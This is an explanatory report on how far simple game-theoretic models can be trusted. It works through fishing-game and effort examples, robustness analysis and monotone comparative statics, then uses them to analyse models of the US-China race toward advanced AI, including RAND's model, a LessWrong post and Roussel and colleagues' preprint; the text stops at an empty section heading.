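# When simple game-theoretic models of strategic interaction involving AI can be trusted

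## What a simple game model can show, and why marginal cost matters

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what other parties choose. A game has players, an action set for each player (the list or range of choices open to it) and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player. A simplified game model has only a few players, a few actions and payoffs calculated from a few parameters.

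Writers on artificial intelligence rely heavily on simple game models, especially to reason about a race between countries or companies to build powerful systems, but also about treaties, inspections and conflict between people and machines. The real situations have many actors, finely graded choices, uncertain costs and years of moves and countermoves. Which of a simple model's conclusions carry over to these situations depends in good part on whether behaviour responds to total cost or to marginal cost, which is how much the cost grows when a player does a little more.

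### A game in four cells

Two crews fish the same bay. Each season, each crew chooses between light and heavy fishing. Heavy fishing brings in a larger catch, but it burns extra fuel at a cost *c* and leaves less for the other crew. Crew A's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | B fishes lightly | B fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **A fishes lightly** | 4, 4 | 2, 6 − c |
| **A fishes heavily** | 6 − c, 2 | 3 − c, 3 − c |

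Switching from light to heavy fishing gains A 2 − c if B fishes lightly and 1 − c if B fishes heavily. These two differences determine how both crews behave.

Suppose c is 0.5. Both differences are positive, so heavy fishing is a dominant strategy, an action that is best for a player whatever the others do. Both crews fish heavily and get 2.5 each, although both would get 4 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the harmful action is dominant although both players prefer mutual restraint. The outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can gain by changing only its own choice, not that the outcome is good.

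If fuel becomes more expensive and c rises to 1.5, fishing heavily instead of lightly gains a crew 0.5 when the other fishes lightly and loses it 0.5 when the other fishes heavily. Each crew then wants to fish heavily only if the other does not, which makes this a game of Chicken. It has two Nash equilibria in which one crew fishes heavily and the other lightly, and the payoffs don't determine which crew does which. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each crew chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. If B fishes heavily with probability q, A expects 4 − 2q from light fishing and 6 − c − 3q from heavy fishing. These are equal when q = 2 − c, so at c = 1.5 each crew fishes heavily half the time in this equilibrium. Once c passes 2, light fishing is dominant, so both crews fish lightly.

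Comparative statics is the study of how an equilibrium shifts when one parameter changes. In the mixed equilibrium, raising c from 1.2 to 1.5 lowers the probability of heavy fishing from 0.8 to 0.5. Intuition about who responds to a cost is unreliable in mixed equilibria, because B fishes heavily with whatever probability makes A indifferent between its options. If fuel becomes more expensive for A alone, B fishes heavily less often and A's behavior doesn't change.

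Suppose next that the harbour charges each crew a mooring fee of 1, however it fishes. Every payoff in the table falls by 1, but the differences 2 − c and 1 − c stay the same, so the equilibria do too. The fee therefore has no effect on how crews fish, although the fuel cost c has a large effect. In this model, c is both the total extra cost of heavy fishing and the cost of the only step a crew can take. Separating the two requires a model with a range of actions. With only two actions, someone can move from "the cost is large" to "the cost deters" without noticing that these are different claims.

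### Total cost and marginal cost

Take a single player who chooses an amount of effort e. Effort brings a benefit B(e) and costs C(e) + K, where K is a fixed cost that does not vary with effort. The cost level is the whole sum, C(e) + K. The marginal cost is the extra cost of going one step further, which for very small steps is the slope C′(e). As long as benefits flatten out and costs steepen, the best effort is the one at which the next small step would bring exactly as much as it costs:

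B′(e) = C′(e)

K does not appear in this condition because the slope of a constant is zero. For example, if B(e) = 12e − e² and C(e) = e², the condition is 12 − 2e = 2e, so the best effort is 3. The answer is the same if effort can only change in whole units.

| Effort | Benefit | Cost without K | Benefit minus cost | Extra benefit of the last step | Extra cost of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
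| 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 27 | 9 | 18 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 35 | 25 | 10 | 3 | 9 |

Going from 2 to 3 is worthwhile because it adds 7 in benefit and 5 in cost, but going from 3 to 4 adds only 5 in benefit and 7 in cost. A fixed cost of 5 or 10 lowers every figure in the fourth column by the same amount, so 3 is still the best choice.

Total and marginal cost can even move in opposite directions, so a prediction based on total cost alone can get the change in effort wrong. Suppose that K = 10 and C(e) = e² at first, and that the fixed cost is then removed and the variable cost doubled, so that C(e) = 2e². The player's total cost is now lower at every effort up to 3 (18 instead of 19 at an effort of 3), but its best effort falls from 3 to 2 because the marginal cost of effort has doubled.

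The total does matter in some situations, and they are common enough that nobody should treat the cancelling of K as a law.

A fixed cost K can affect whether the player takes part, but not how much effort it makes if it does. If the player can avoid K by making no effort, it compares its best payoff from taking part, 18 − K, with zero. With a fixed cost of 17, its effort stays at 3, while with a fixed cost of 19, it makes no effort. If the player has already spent K and cannot get it back, K doesn't affect whether it takes part either.

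All-or-nothing choices are another case. Suppose a player can choose only no effort or an effort of 5. The marginal cost of acting is then the full 25 + K, and the player acts only if K is below 10. At K = 12, this player would stay out, while a player free to choose any effort would enter, choose 3 and come out 6 ahead. The fishing game also has an all-or-nothing choice, which is why c mattered so much in it.

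The remaining case is the corner solution, where the best choice is at the edge of the permitted range. Suppose a rule caps effort at 2. At the cap, marginal benefit (12 − 2e) is 8 and marginal cost (2e) is 4, so a little more effort would still raise the player's payoff. The player would therefore reduce effort only if marginal cost rose by more than 4. A fixed cost can itself create a corner. If a player with 12 to spend must first pay K = 8, the remaining 4 covers an effort of at most 2. When marginal benefit rises with effort, the condition B′ = C′ can identify the worst choice. With a benefit of e², a cost of 3e and a range from 0 to 5, the slopes match at 1.5, where the player loses 2.25. The best choice is at one of the two ends, and finding it requires comparing their total payoffs, which are 0 and 10.

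### Possible, which way, how much

A model can support claims of different strengths, and disputes about whether it is "realistic enough" often go wrong because nobody has said which claim it is meant to support.

The weakest claim a simple model can support is that an outcome is possible. The fishing game at c = 0.5 shows that two crews can overfish a bay even though both would prefer restraint and neither is malicious or confused. One consistent example is enough to establish that possibility, but forecasting overfishing requires information from outside the model, because at c = 2.5 the same game ends in restraint.

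A claim about direction, such as that a tax on effort lowers effort, goes further. The modeller must be right about which actions are open and whether the tax makes each further step more or less attractive, but doesn't need exact formulas. A claim about size needs by far the most realism, because it does depend on the exact formulas. In the example above, a tax of t on each unit of effort changes the best effort to 3 − t/4. With C(e) = 2e², the best effort becomes 2 − t/6. Effort falls in both cases, but a tax of 4 lowers it by a full unit in the first and by two thirds of a unit in the second, and only by measuring the real cost curve could we tell which figure to believe.

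Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, described the same trade-off in biology. He argued that a manageable model cannot maximise generality, realism and precision together. Many fishery biologists gave up generality and got testable numbers for particular stocks, while most physicists who moved into the field gave up realism. Levins preferred to give up precision. He assumed only that a curve rises or falls, or bends one way or the other, and accepted that his predictions would be inequalities, which give the direction of an effect but not its size.

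### Testing a model against its relatives

Even a claim about the direction of an effect may depend on a simplification made to keep the algebra easy. Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that share a central assumption but simplify everything else differently. If the models agreed, he called the result a robust theorem, because it was less likely to depend on any one model's simplifications.

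Levins's worked example is the proposition that species in uncertain environments evolve broad niches, meaning that they come to tolerate a wide range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two alternative habitats, from one with a continuous range of environments, and from one that adds a simple genetic system. He contrasted it with a result that does not hold up when the model changes. In the standard equation of population growth, dx/dt = rx(M − x)/M, x is the population, M is the number that the environment can support, and r is the intrinsic rate of increase. One can derive from this equation that a higher r means a smaller average population. But r here governs how fast a population crashes from above M as well as how fast it grows from below, and nobody intended r to describe crashes when defining it. Adding a term −px for animals lost to outside predators reverses the conclusion,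 because the population then settles at M(1 − p/r), which rises with r. Levins called the theorem fragile and declined to assert it as a biological fact.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, argued that much of theoretical economics is this kind of robustness analysis, and they sorted assumptions by purpose. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism the modeller cares about, such as two crews drawing on one stock of fish. Galilean assumptions set aside real influences, such as the weather, to isolate that mechanism. Tractability assumptions, such as the choice of 12e − e² for a benefit curve, only make the mathematics workable. If a result collapses when a tractability assumption changes, it may be an artefact of the algebra. A result that changes along with a Galilean assumption shows that the omitted factor matters.

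Kuorikoski and colleagues' main example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry clusters in one region. It predicts clustering when economies of scale are high, firms have strong market power and transport is cheap. Krugman used a particular function for consumers' tastes and assumed that a fraction of every shipment is lost in transit. Later economists replaced both assumptions with others that were no more realistic, and the prediction still held. When they added a cost of shipping farm goods, which Krugman had left out, industry could spread out even where manufactured goods were cheap to ship. Kuorikoski and colleagues take the first finding as reassurance that the prediction doesn't depend on those particular mathematical assumptions, and the second as the discovery of another force that affects where industry locates.

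The standing objection is that this procedure only compares models with one another. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, argued that if one model in the set is true, whatever they all imply is true. Usually, though, the modeller knows that every model is false, or does not know whether any is true, and then their agreement may reflect something that the models share and the world lacks. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, replied to a similar complaint from the economist Robert Sugden that a model is better seen as an aid to inference than as a miniature world, and that varying the assumptions checks the reliability of the inference. Kuorikoski and colleagues added that a model need not be true or false as a whole. Someone who trusts the substantial assumptions but doubts the tractability assumptions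 has good reason to be more confident in the result after learning that it does not depend on the doubtful ones.

The reply works only if someone has varied the doubtful assumption. Kuorikoski and colleagues acknowledge this in a note about evolutionary biology, where many models agreed that selection between groups has no effect. The philosopher William Wimsatt argued that the agreement came from a bias built into all of them. In 2011, Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected that models are rarely independent in the way the method requires. *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2012) answered them, partly by clarifying the original claims. Varying a model gives reason to trust its conclusion only with respect to the features varied, so ten simplified games that all give each player two actions can agree perfectly and still provide no evidence that the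 restriction to two actions is harmless.

### Directions without formulas

Testing alternative formulas one by one is slow and can never cover them all. Monotone comparative statics, a branch of economic theory, covers whole families of formulas at once by finding conditions under which a choice moves in one direction whatever the exact formula.

The older method differentiates the condition B′ = C′ to find which way the best choice moves. *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes* (Sarver 2023) says this requires smooth curves, a payoff that bends downward everywhere, and a best choice away from the edges. In its example of a monopolist whose costs change, the method also requires assumptions about the shape of demand that are hard to believe and seem irrelevant, since only costs have changed.

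The newer method looks at steps. Write f(x, t) for the payoff from choice x when some parameter has the value t. The gain from stepping up from x to some higher choice y is then

G(t) = f(y, t) − f(x, t)

The payoff has *increasing differences* if, for any two choices, the gain G(t) from moving to the higher one never falls as t grows. Donald Topkis proved in 1978 that the best choice then never falls as t rises, apart from ties. If the best choice did fall from a high x to a low one, G must have been at least zero at the old t, because the high choice was best there. Increasing differences mean that G is at least as large at the new t. But the low choice is best at the new t, so G can't be above zero there. G is therefore exactly zero at both values of t, and the player was indifferent between the two choices all along. The result doesn't require smooth curves or a continuous range of choices,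 so it applies even to a choice between two actions.

The theorem generalizes the point about fixed costs. Its condition depends only on differences between choices, so a cost that is the same for every choice drops out, however large it is and however it changes. Sarver also considers a fixed cost that a firm pays only if it operates. The cost difference between producing nothing and producing something then includes the fixed cost, so his condition for higher output requires that neither the fixed cost nor the marginal cost rise. The theorem therefore covers the participation exception without special treatment.

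Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition. For a single choice, the condition is single crossing, which means that if a higher choice is better at a low value of the parameter, it is still better at a high one, though not necessarily by as much. When a player makes several choices at once, those choices must also reinforce one another. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, loosened this last requirement for comparisons between two situations and used the result to study when lower marginal costs lead a monopolist to make more of every product.

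Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2006), in *Monotone Comparative Statics for Models of Politics*, brought the method to political science, where researchers can usually only guess the exact shape of a payoff. They recommended it because it avoids assumptions that have no political justification, and because testing its predictions requires only data that rank cases as higher or lower. Some simplifications are also harmless. Milgrom (1994), in *Comparing Optima*, proved that when a decision trades benefits against costs, many conclusions about the direction in which a choice changes hold for general benefit functions if they hold for simplified ones. For example, if such a conclusion about a cautious investor holds whenever expected returns follow a straight line, it holds for any curve.

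These guarantees are strongest for one decision-maker. With several players, a change in a parameter affects each player directly and also through the others' responses. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Comparing Equilibria*, extended the approach to equilibria, including cases with more than one, and gave a formal way to tell which assumptions a conclusion depends on. The direct and indirect effects work in the same direction when one player's effort encourages the other's, but in opposite directions when it discourages the other's. Roy and Sabarwal, in *Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes*, showed that in the second kind of game the equilibrium still moves in the expected direction if the indirect effect does not outweigh the direct one.

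A player's reaction to its rival can outweigh the direct effect of a higher cost. Suppose the crews choose hours at sea instead of light or heavy fishing, and both face a fuel tax t, but B's old engine burns four times as much fuel as A's. A's best response is 12 − t − b/2 hours when B fishes b hours, and B's is 12 − 4t − a/2 when A fishes a hours. Without the tax, each fishes 8 hours. With t = 0.75, B drops to 4.5 hours and A rises to 9, even though A's fuel now costs more, because B leaves it more fish. Ruling out this kind of reversal requires knowing roughly how strongly each player reacts to the other, so even a claim about the direction of a change can depend on some knowledge of the size of these reactions.

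## Two countries, two speeds: which game is the AI race?

People who doubt that the United States and China could agree to slow down AI often say that the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither would keep to an agreement without enforcement. Their critics reply that the race is a stag hunt, a game in which mutual restraint and mutual harm are both equilibria and both players prefer restraint. Each country would then keep to an agreement as long as it expected the other to. Both camps use models with two countries and two actions, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they assume changes when both countries are reckless instead of one.

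### RAND's two-speed race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, presents one of the simplest of these models. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Two countries choose once, at the same time, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by moving resources away from risk mitigation. The model assumes that one of them will succeed.

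The country that develops the technology first receives A. The other receives B, its benefit from adopting that technology. At equal speeds, each country has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x < 0.5. Acceleration by either country also lowers both payoffs by c, which represents dangers such as new weapons in the wrong hands, an AI that nobody controls, or conflict between great powers. Before subtracting c, each country expects m, the average of A and B, at equal speeds. If only one accelerates, it expects m + s and its rival expects m − s, where s = (0.5 − x)(A − B). Country 1's expected payoff comes first in each cell.

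| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | m, m | m − s − c, m + s − c |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | m + s − c, m − s − c | m − c, m − c |

Suppose that country 2 keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, country 1 raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x and brings the cost c on itself, so it gains

s − c = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

If country 2 accelerates, country 1 can raise its chance from x to 0.5 by doing the same. It now bears c whatever it does, so c drops out and it gains

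s = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

This second amount is positive whenever coming first is worth more than coming second. A country therefore always wants to accelerate if its rival does, and the type of game depends only on the first amount. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because accelerating is dominant even though each country would be better off by c if both held back. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is below c, a country prefers the baseline if its rival does too, and the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

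If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Winning is worth 80 more than losing, so this increase is worth 16. With c = 10, a country gains 6 by accelerating against a slow rival and 16 by accelerating against a fast one. With c = 30, it loses 14 by accelerating against a slow rival but still gains 16 against a fast one.

Abraham and colleagues sometimes describe their rule as a comparison between the risks and the reward gap A − B. This wording makes the prisoner's dilemma seem easier to reach than it is under their algebra. In the example the gap is 80, yet any c above 16 is enough for a stag hunt, because a country gains only a fifth of the gap by speeding up. It can never gain more than half, since x cannot fall below zero. The relevant benefit is what a country gains by speeding up, which may be small even when the prize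 is immense. High stakes alone don't determine which game is being played, since making A, B and c all ten times larger leaves the game unchanged.

### What the second accelerator adds

In the model, the first country to accelerate imposes all of c on both countries, and the second adds nothing. Even if c were a million, a country facing an accelerating rival would still gain 16 by joining in. For that country, c is like the mooring fee in the fishing example, which each crew had to pay however it fished. Because of this assumption, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the catastrophe.

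Abraham and colleagues list the assumption among their limitations. They note that the game would change if two accelerating countries made a catastrophe more likely than one does, but leave that case for future work. The calculation below is original to this report. It keeps A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. The first country to accelerate adds c₁ to the cost that both countries bear, and the second adds c₂. A country then gains 16 − c₁ by accelerating against a slow rival and 16 − c₂ by accelerating against a fast one. When both accelerate, the total cost to each, c₁ + c₂, is 30 in all three tables.

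**15 from the first accelerator, 15 from the second: a prisoner's dilemma**

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60, 60 | 29, 61 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 61, 29 | 30, 30 |

**20 from the first, 10 from the second: a stag hunt**

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60, 60 | 24, 56 |
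| **Country 1: accelerated** | 56, 24 | 30, 30 |

**10 from the first, 20 from the second: chicken**

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 66, 34 | 30, 30 |

In every table, each country gets 60 if both hold back and 30 if both accelerate, so knowing how bad a full race would be isn't enough to tell which game the countries are playing. In the first table, each country accelerates whatever it expects its rival to do. In the second, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 40% likely to accelerate. The third has two equilibria in which neither country randomizes, and in each of them one country accelerates and gets 66 while the other holds back and gets 34.

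The total still limits which games are possible. If it is below 32, twice the gain from speed, the loss from at least one of the two steps must be less than 16, so restraint cannot be dominant. If it is above 32, the loss from at least one step must be more than 16, which rules out the prisoner's dilemma. A total of 40 makes restraint dominant if it is split equally between the steps, but produces RAND's stag hunt if it all falls on the first.

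How the danger is realistically split between the first country to speed up and the second depends on its source. If one careless developer is enough to release an AI that nobody can control, most of the danger comes when the first country speeds up. If a country racing alone has enough of a lead to pause when something looks wrong, but can no longer pause once its rival speeds up too, more of the danger comes with the second. The risk of a war between great powers could also come mainly with the second, if such a war starts only when both governments are in a hurry.

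A simpler change splits the cost without any new numbers. In RAND's table, both countries incur c even when the cautious country wins against an accelerating rival. Suppose instead that they incur it only if the winner had accelerated. The first country to accelerate, which wins 70% of the time against a slow rival, then adds 0.7c to each country's expected cost, and the second adds the remaining 0.3c. Accelerating is dominant while c is below about 23. From there to about 53 the game is a stag hunt, and above 53 neither country would accelerate even against a rival that did. The new assumption is at least as plausible as the old one, so the theorem that mutual acceleration is an equilibrium at any cost is fragile in Levins's terms.

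With a single cost c, chicken could arise only if c were negative, meaning that acceleration did more good than harm. Abraham and colleagues argue that the slower country would also have to be more likely to win, and they consider chicken generally unrealistic. In the third table, chicken arises with a positive cost and a slower country that usually loses.

The difference matters for policy. Abraham and colleagues observe that a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too in all the games they analyse, and they recommend ways for each country to verify what the other is doing. That advice is sound in a stag hunt, because each country only needs assurance that the other will hold back. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, verification alone changes nothing, because a country does better by accelerating even if its rival has demonstrably stopped. In chicken, verification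 could backfire, because a country that learns its rival is holding back gains 6 by speeding up.

### How likely must disaster be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, sets out a closely related model. Each side either builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, or doesn't build it at all. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that wins the race and keeps control of its AI gains W, and the other side loses W. With probability p, the winner loses control of its AI and both sides suffer a harm D, called doom in the post. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected gain from winning and expected loss from losing cancel.

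| | Side 2 pauses | Side 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 pauses** | 0, 0 | −(1 − p)W − pD, (1 − p)W − pD |
| **Side 1 builds** | (1 − p)W − pD, −(1 − p)W − pD | −pD, −pD |

Against a side that pauses, building pays if (1 − p)W is larger than pD. Collecting the terms in p gives

p < W / (W + D)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it, because a country always gains (1 − p)W by building if the other builds. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

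If W = 10 and D = 90, for example, a country that builds alone at a 5% risk expects to gain 5, so pausing is unstable. At a 20% risk, it expects to lose 10 and would rather pause with its rival. But if the rival builds, the country expects to lose 26 by pausing and 18 by building.

The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear deterrence offers no precedent for a halt to AI. As quoted in the post, Ash argued that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a dangerous AI and firing it are the same act. A country that abstains cannot retaliate if its rival secretly succeeds, so he thought holding back makes sense only if the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The 50% threshold follows algebraically from assuming that doom is as bad as victory is good. The harm of losing the race does not affect the threshold, since a country deciding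 whether to break a mutual pause is not about to lose.

How bad it is to lose does affect how much trust a pause requires. In the example with a 20% risk, a side should pause only if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is below 56%. If losing to the rival were worth -30 instead of -10, with winning still worth 10, that threshold would drop to 38%. So a government that dreads coming second could be in a stag hunt and still race, and Ash's worry is more convincing as a reason for distrust than as a claim about which game the countries are in.

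The other weak point is the ratio of D to W. The author calls a ratio of nine conservative and points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, have put the risk at 10% or more. One commenter on the post replied that W could equal or exceed D for someone who hopes to fill the universe with things he values, and added that a leader might see fast progress as his own chance to escape ageing and death. If W is at least as large as D, the threshold is 50% or higher. Nobody has measured the ratio, and company heads' estimates of p are weak evidence of what a government would be willing to give up.

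Despite their different titles, this model and RAND's have nearly the same structure. The chance of doom is p whether one side builds or both do, so the second builder again adds no danger. Each model can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on the values used, and the two differ mainly in which values are considered likely.

In the comments, the author considered what happens if a misaligned AI on the losing side can also cause doom. (An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its makers did not intend.) Pausing can then be the only equilibrium across the whole upper range of probabilities, and the point at which that range begins depends on how dangerous a loser's AI is. A calculation of this text's own indicates how much this could matter. Let each AI be misaligned independently with probability p, and let a loser's misaligned AI cause doom with probability r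 even when the winner's AI is sound. The second builder now adds p(1 − p)r to the chance of doom, and building against a builder pays only if

p < W / (rD)

When D is nine times W and r = 1, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of 10% and restraint becomes dominant at about 11%, so the game is a stag hunt only in the narrow range between. With r = 0.5, restraint becomes dominant at about 22%. The original model in effect sets r to zero, on the assumption that the first ASI can defeat or prevent all others. If that assumption is wrong, fear that the rival will build is no longer a sufficient reason to build.

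### A pause between unequal rivals

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one country to be ahead. Each country either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, which is between 0 and 1. In a catastrophe each country loses C, which may be many times larger than the value of winning. The winner causes a catastrophe with probability 0.15 if it raced and never if it paused, so only the winner's caution affects the risk, as in the simple change to RAND's table above.

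The frontrunner's lead is Δ. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Racing against a state that pauses has the same effect on the odds as adding 0.15 to the racer's lead. The parameter σ determines how sharply a lead translates into victory. Roussel and colleagues interpret it as uncertainty about whether and when ASI is possible, but one of the two states always wins in their formulas, so σ is more like the amount of luck in the race. Pausing in their model therefore means putting safety first, not permanently banning ASI, which one of the two states still gets in the end.

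Their formulas give two thresholds for each state: the value of C above which it would pause if its rival paused, and the value above which it would pause even if its rival raced. At exact parity the two states have the same thresholds, and putting three of the settings that the authors plot into their formulas gives these values:

| Winner's advantage | σ | Mutual pause is an equilibrium above C = | Mutual racing stops being an equilibrium above C = |
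|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 neither races. The thresholds are far apart because the first racer adds most of the danger. A single racer wins 82% of the time, so it brings a 12% chance of catastrophe, and a second racer adds only 3 percentage points. Racing raises a state's chance of winning by 32 points in both cases, so deterring the second racer takes a far larger C than deterring the first, but unlike in RAND's model, a large enough C does deter it.

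A lead can split the states' interests. If C is 3, the winner's advantage is 1 and σ is 0.1, states at parity could settle on a mutual pause. But if one state has a lead of 0.2, which means an 88% chance of winning at equal speeds, it has so little to gain from racing that it will pause whatever its rival does. The laggard has enough to gain that it races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion, and a symmetrical table cannot produce it as the only equilibrium.

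All of these numbers depend on the 15% risk, which the authors chose after considering surveys of AI researchers. They mention that median forecasts of human extinction are often closer to 5%. At 5%, the first threshold at parity rises from 1.6 to 2.9 and the second falls from 8.9 to 5.2, partly because the model uses the same number for the danger of racing and for the speed gained by it. In the model, a safer race therefore also gains less speed, which may not be true in reality.

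Roussel and colleagues describe several limitations. The states in their model choose only once, and they expect that in a longer game pausing would be rational until further safety work was worth less than pre-empting the rival. They also consider a third option, continuing development with more attention to safety, and suspect that it would be the best choice only in narrow conditions. A pause might be harder to sustain with more than two contenders. The model assumes that both states have the same, correct value of C and know exactly who is ahead, and it leaves out domestic politics, including elections. It also ends the race with the first ASI, although a losing state might go on to build its own, the possibility that changed the LessWrong model so much. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called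 for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely.

### The case for the prisoner's dilemma

None of these models rules out a prisoner's dilemma. It arises when governments think the added risk of racing is small, when coming first is worth much more than coming second, and when speed makes a large difference to who comes first. There are serious arguments for each of these conditions.

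Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post, that a few months' delay could leave a country permanently behind, and that this makes any arms control agreement around superintelligence extremely unstable. In the notation of RAND's table, he expects A − B to be huge and x to be close to zero. Capri (2026) similarly wrote in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* that both countries would be safer with restraint on military AI, but each accelerates for fear of falling victim to the other.

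Some evidence also suggests that officials have rated the risk as low. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a memo to his commanders, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a plan for AI on warships and in Marine units adopted the same judgement. Both documents concern the military's adoption of AI, not the creation of AGI, so they are indirect evidence about c. Chinese delegates at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, people who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks,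 told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as a trap.

One government that sees little risk can be enough to make the race a prisoner's dilemma, provided the other believes that joining in will do little further harm. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risk alike, and mention this as another limitation. In their table with A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, suppose that country 1 puts c at 10 and country 2 puts it at 30. Country 1 accelerates whatever country 2 does. Country 2 would have preferred mutual restraint, but it accelerates too because it gains 16 by matching an accelerating rival. If country 2 thought that its own acceleration would add more than 16 to the danger, it would hold back even while country 1 accelerated.

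The size of the first-mover advantage is also open to dispute. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that there is no finish line, that competitors will copy whatever the leader builds, and that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. It puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from more than a year. If rivals catch up that fast, B is not far below A and there is less to race for. But a small gap also brings the countries closer to parity, where Roussel and colleagues found the temptation to cut corners greatest in a winner-take-all race. A small gap can therefore support either side of the dispute, depending on whether a two-month lead brings a lasting advantage.

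Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue against the prisoner's dilemma reading from its own premises. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a technology that powerful, they argue, would also make a race extremely dangerous, because it could provoke a war between great powers, escape control or undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In RAND's terms, A − B (the gain from speed) and c (the harm from the first acceleration) rise together. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes an enormous prize and a negligible risk, but it doesn't settle which game the countries are playing, because the game changes only if c grows faster than A − B.

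Governments and companies are racing, but that is weak evidence about which game they are playing. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Their hurry doesn't show that the horses contain treasure, or that hurrying is in anyone's interest. Racing is an equilibrium of the stag hunt as well as the prisoner's dilemma, so even perfectly rational countries might race in either game. To tell the two apart, we would have to know whether a government would keep racing if it were sure its rival had stopped. The game may also differ between groups within a country. In an earlier essay for TIME, Grace noted that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to the companies' researchers and investors. Those insiders may face a prisoner's dilemma even if their countries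 don't.

Officials have begun to take the danger more seriously. Roussel and colleagues had argued that this was happening, citing open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it shows that many people were worried, but not how they weighed a catastrophe against a victory. Events in 2026 are more direct evidence. The Los Angeles Times reported in May that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, had led officials to discuss reviving an emergency channel for AI. After a summit in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents and to keep talking, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced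 models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, took a more sober view, VOA reported. He thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations allow, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He still saw value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. In a stag hunt, knowing that the other side takes the danger seriously could be enough to make restraint possible. But a hotline would not change either country's reasons for racing in a prisoner's dilemma, unless the talks also changed how much harm it expects from racing.

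## How much restraint to choose: marginal risk and background risk

Developers can usually be slightly more or less careful, for example by testing a system for another month or letting it do a few more kinds of task without approval. A payoff table with only two speeds can't represent these small changes, so it can't distinguish a danger that is large from one that grows quickly as developers loosen their restrictions.

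### Polborn's model

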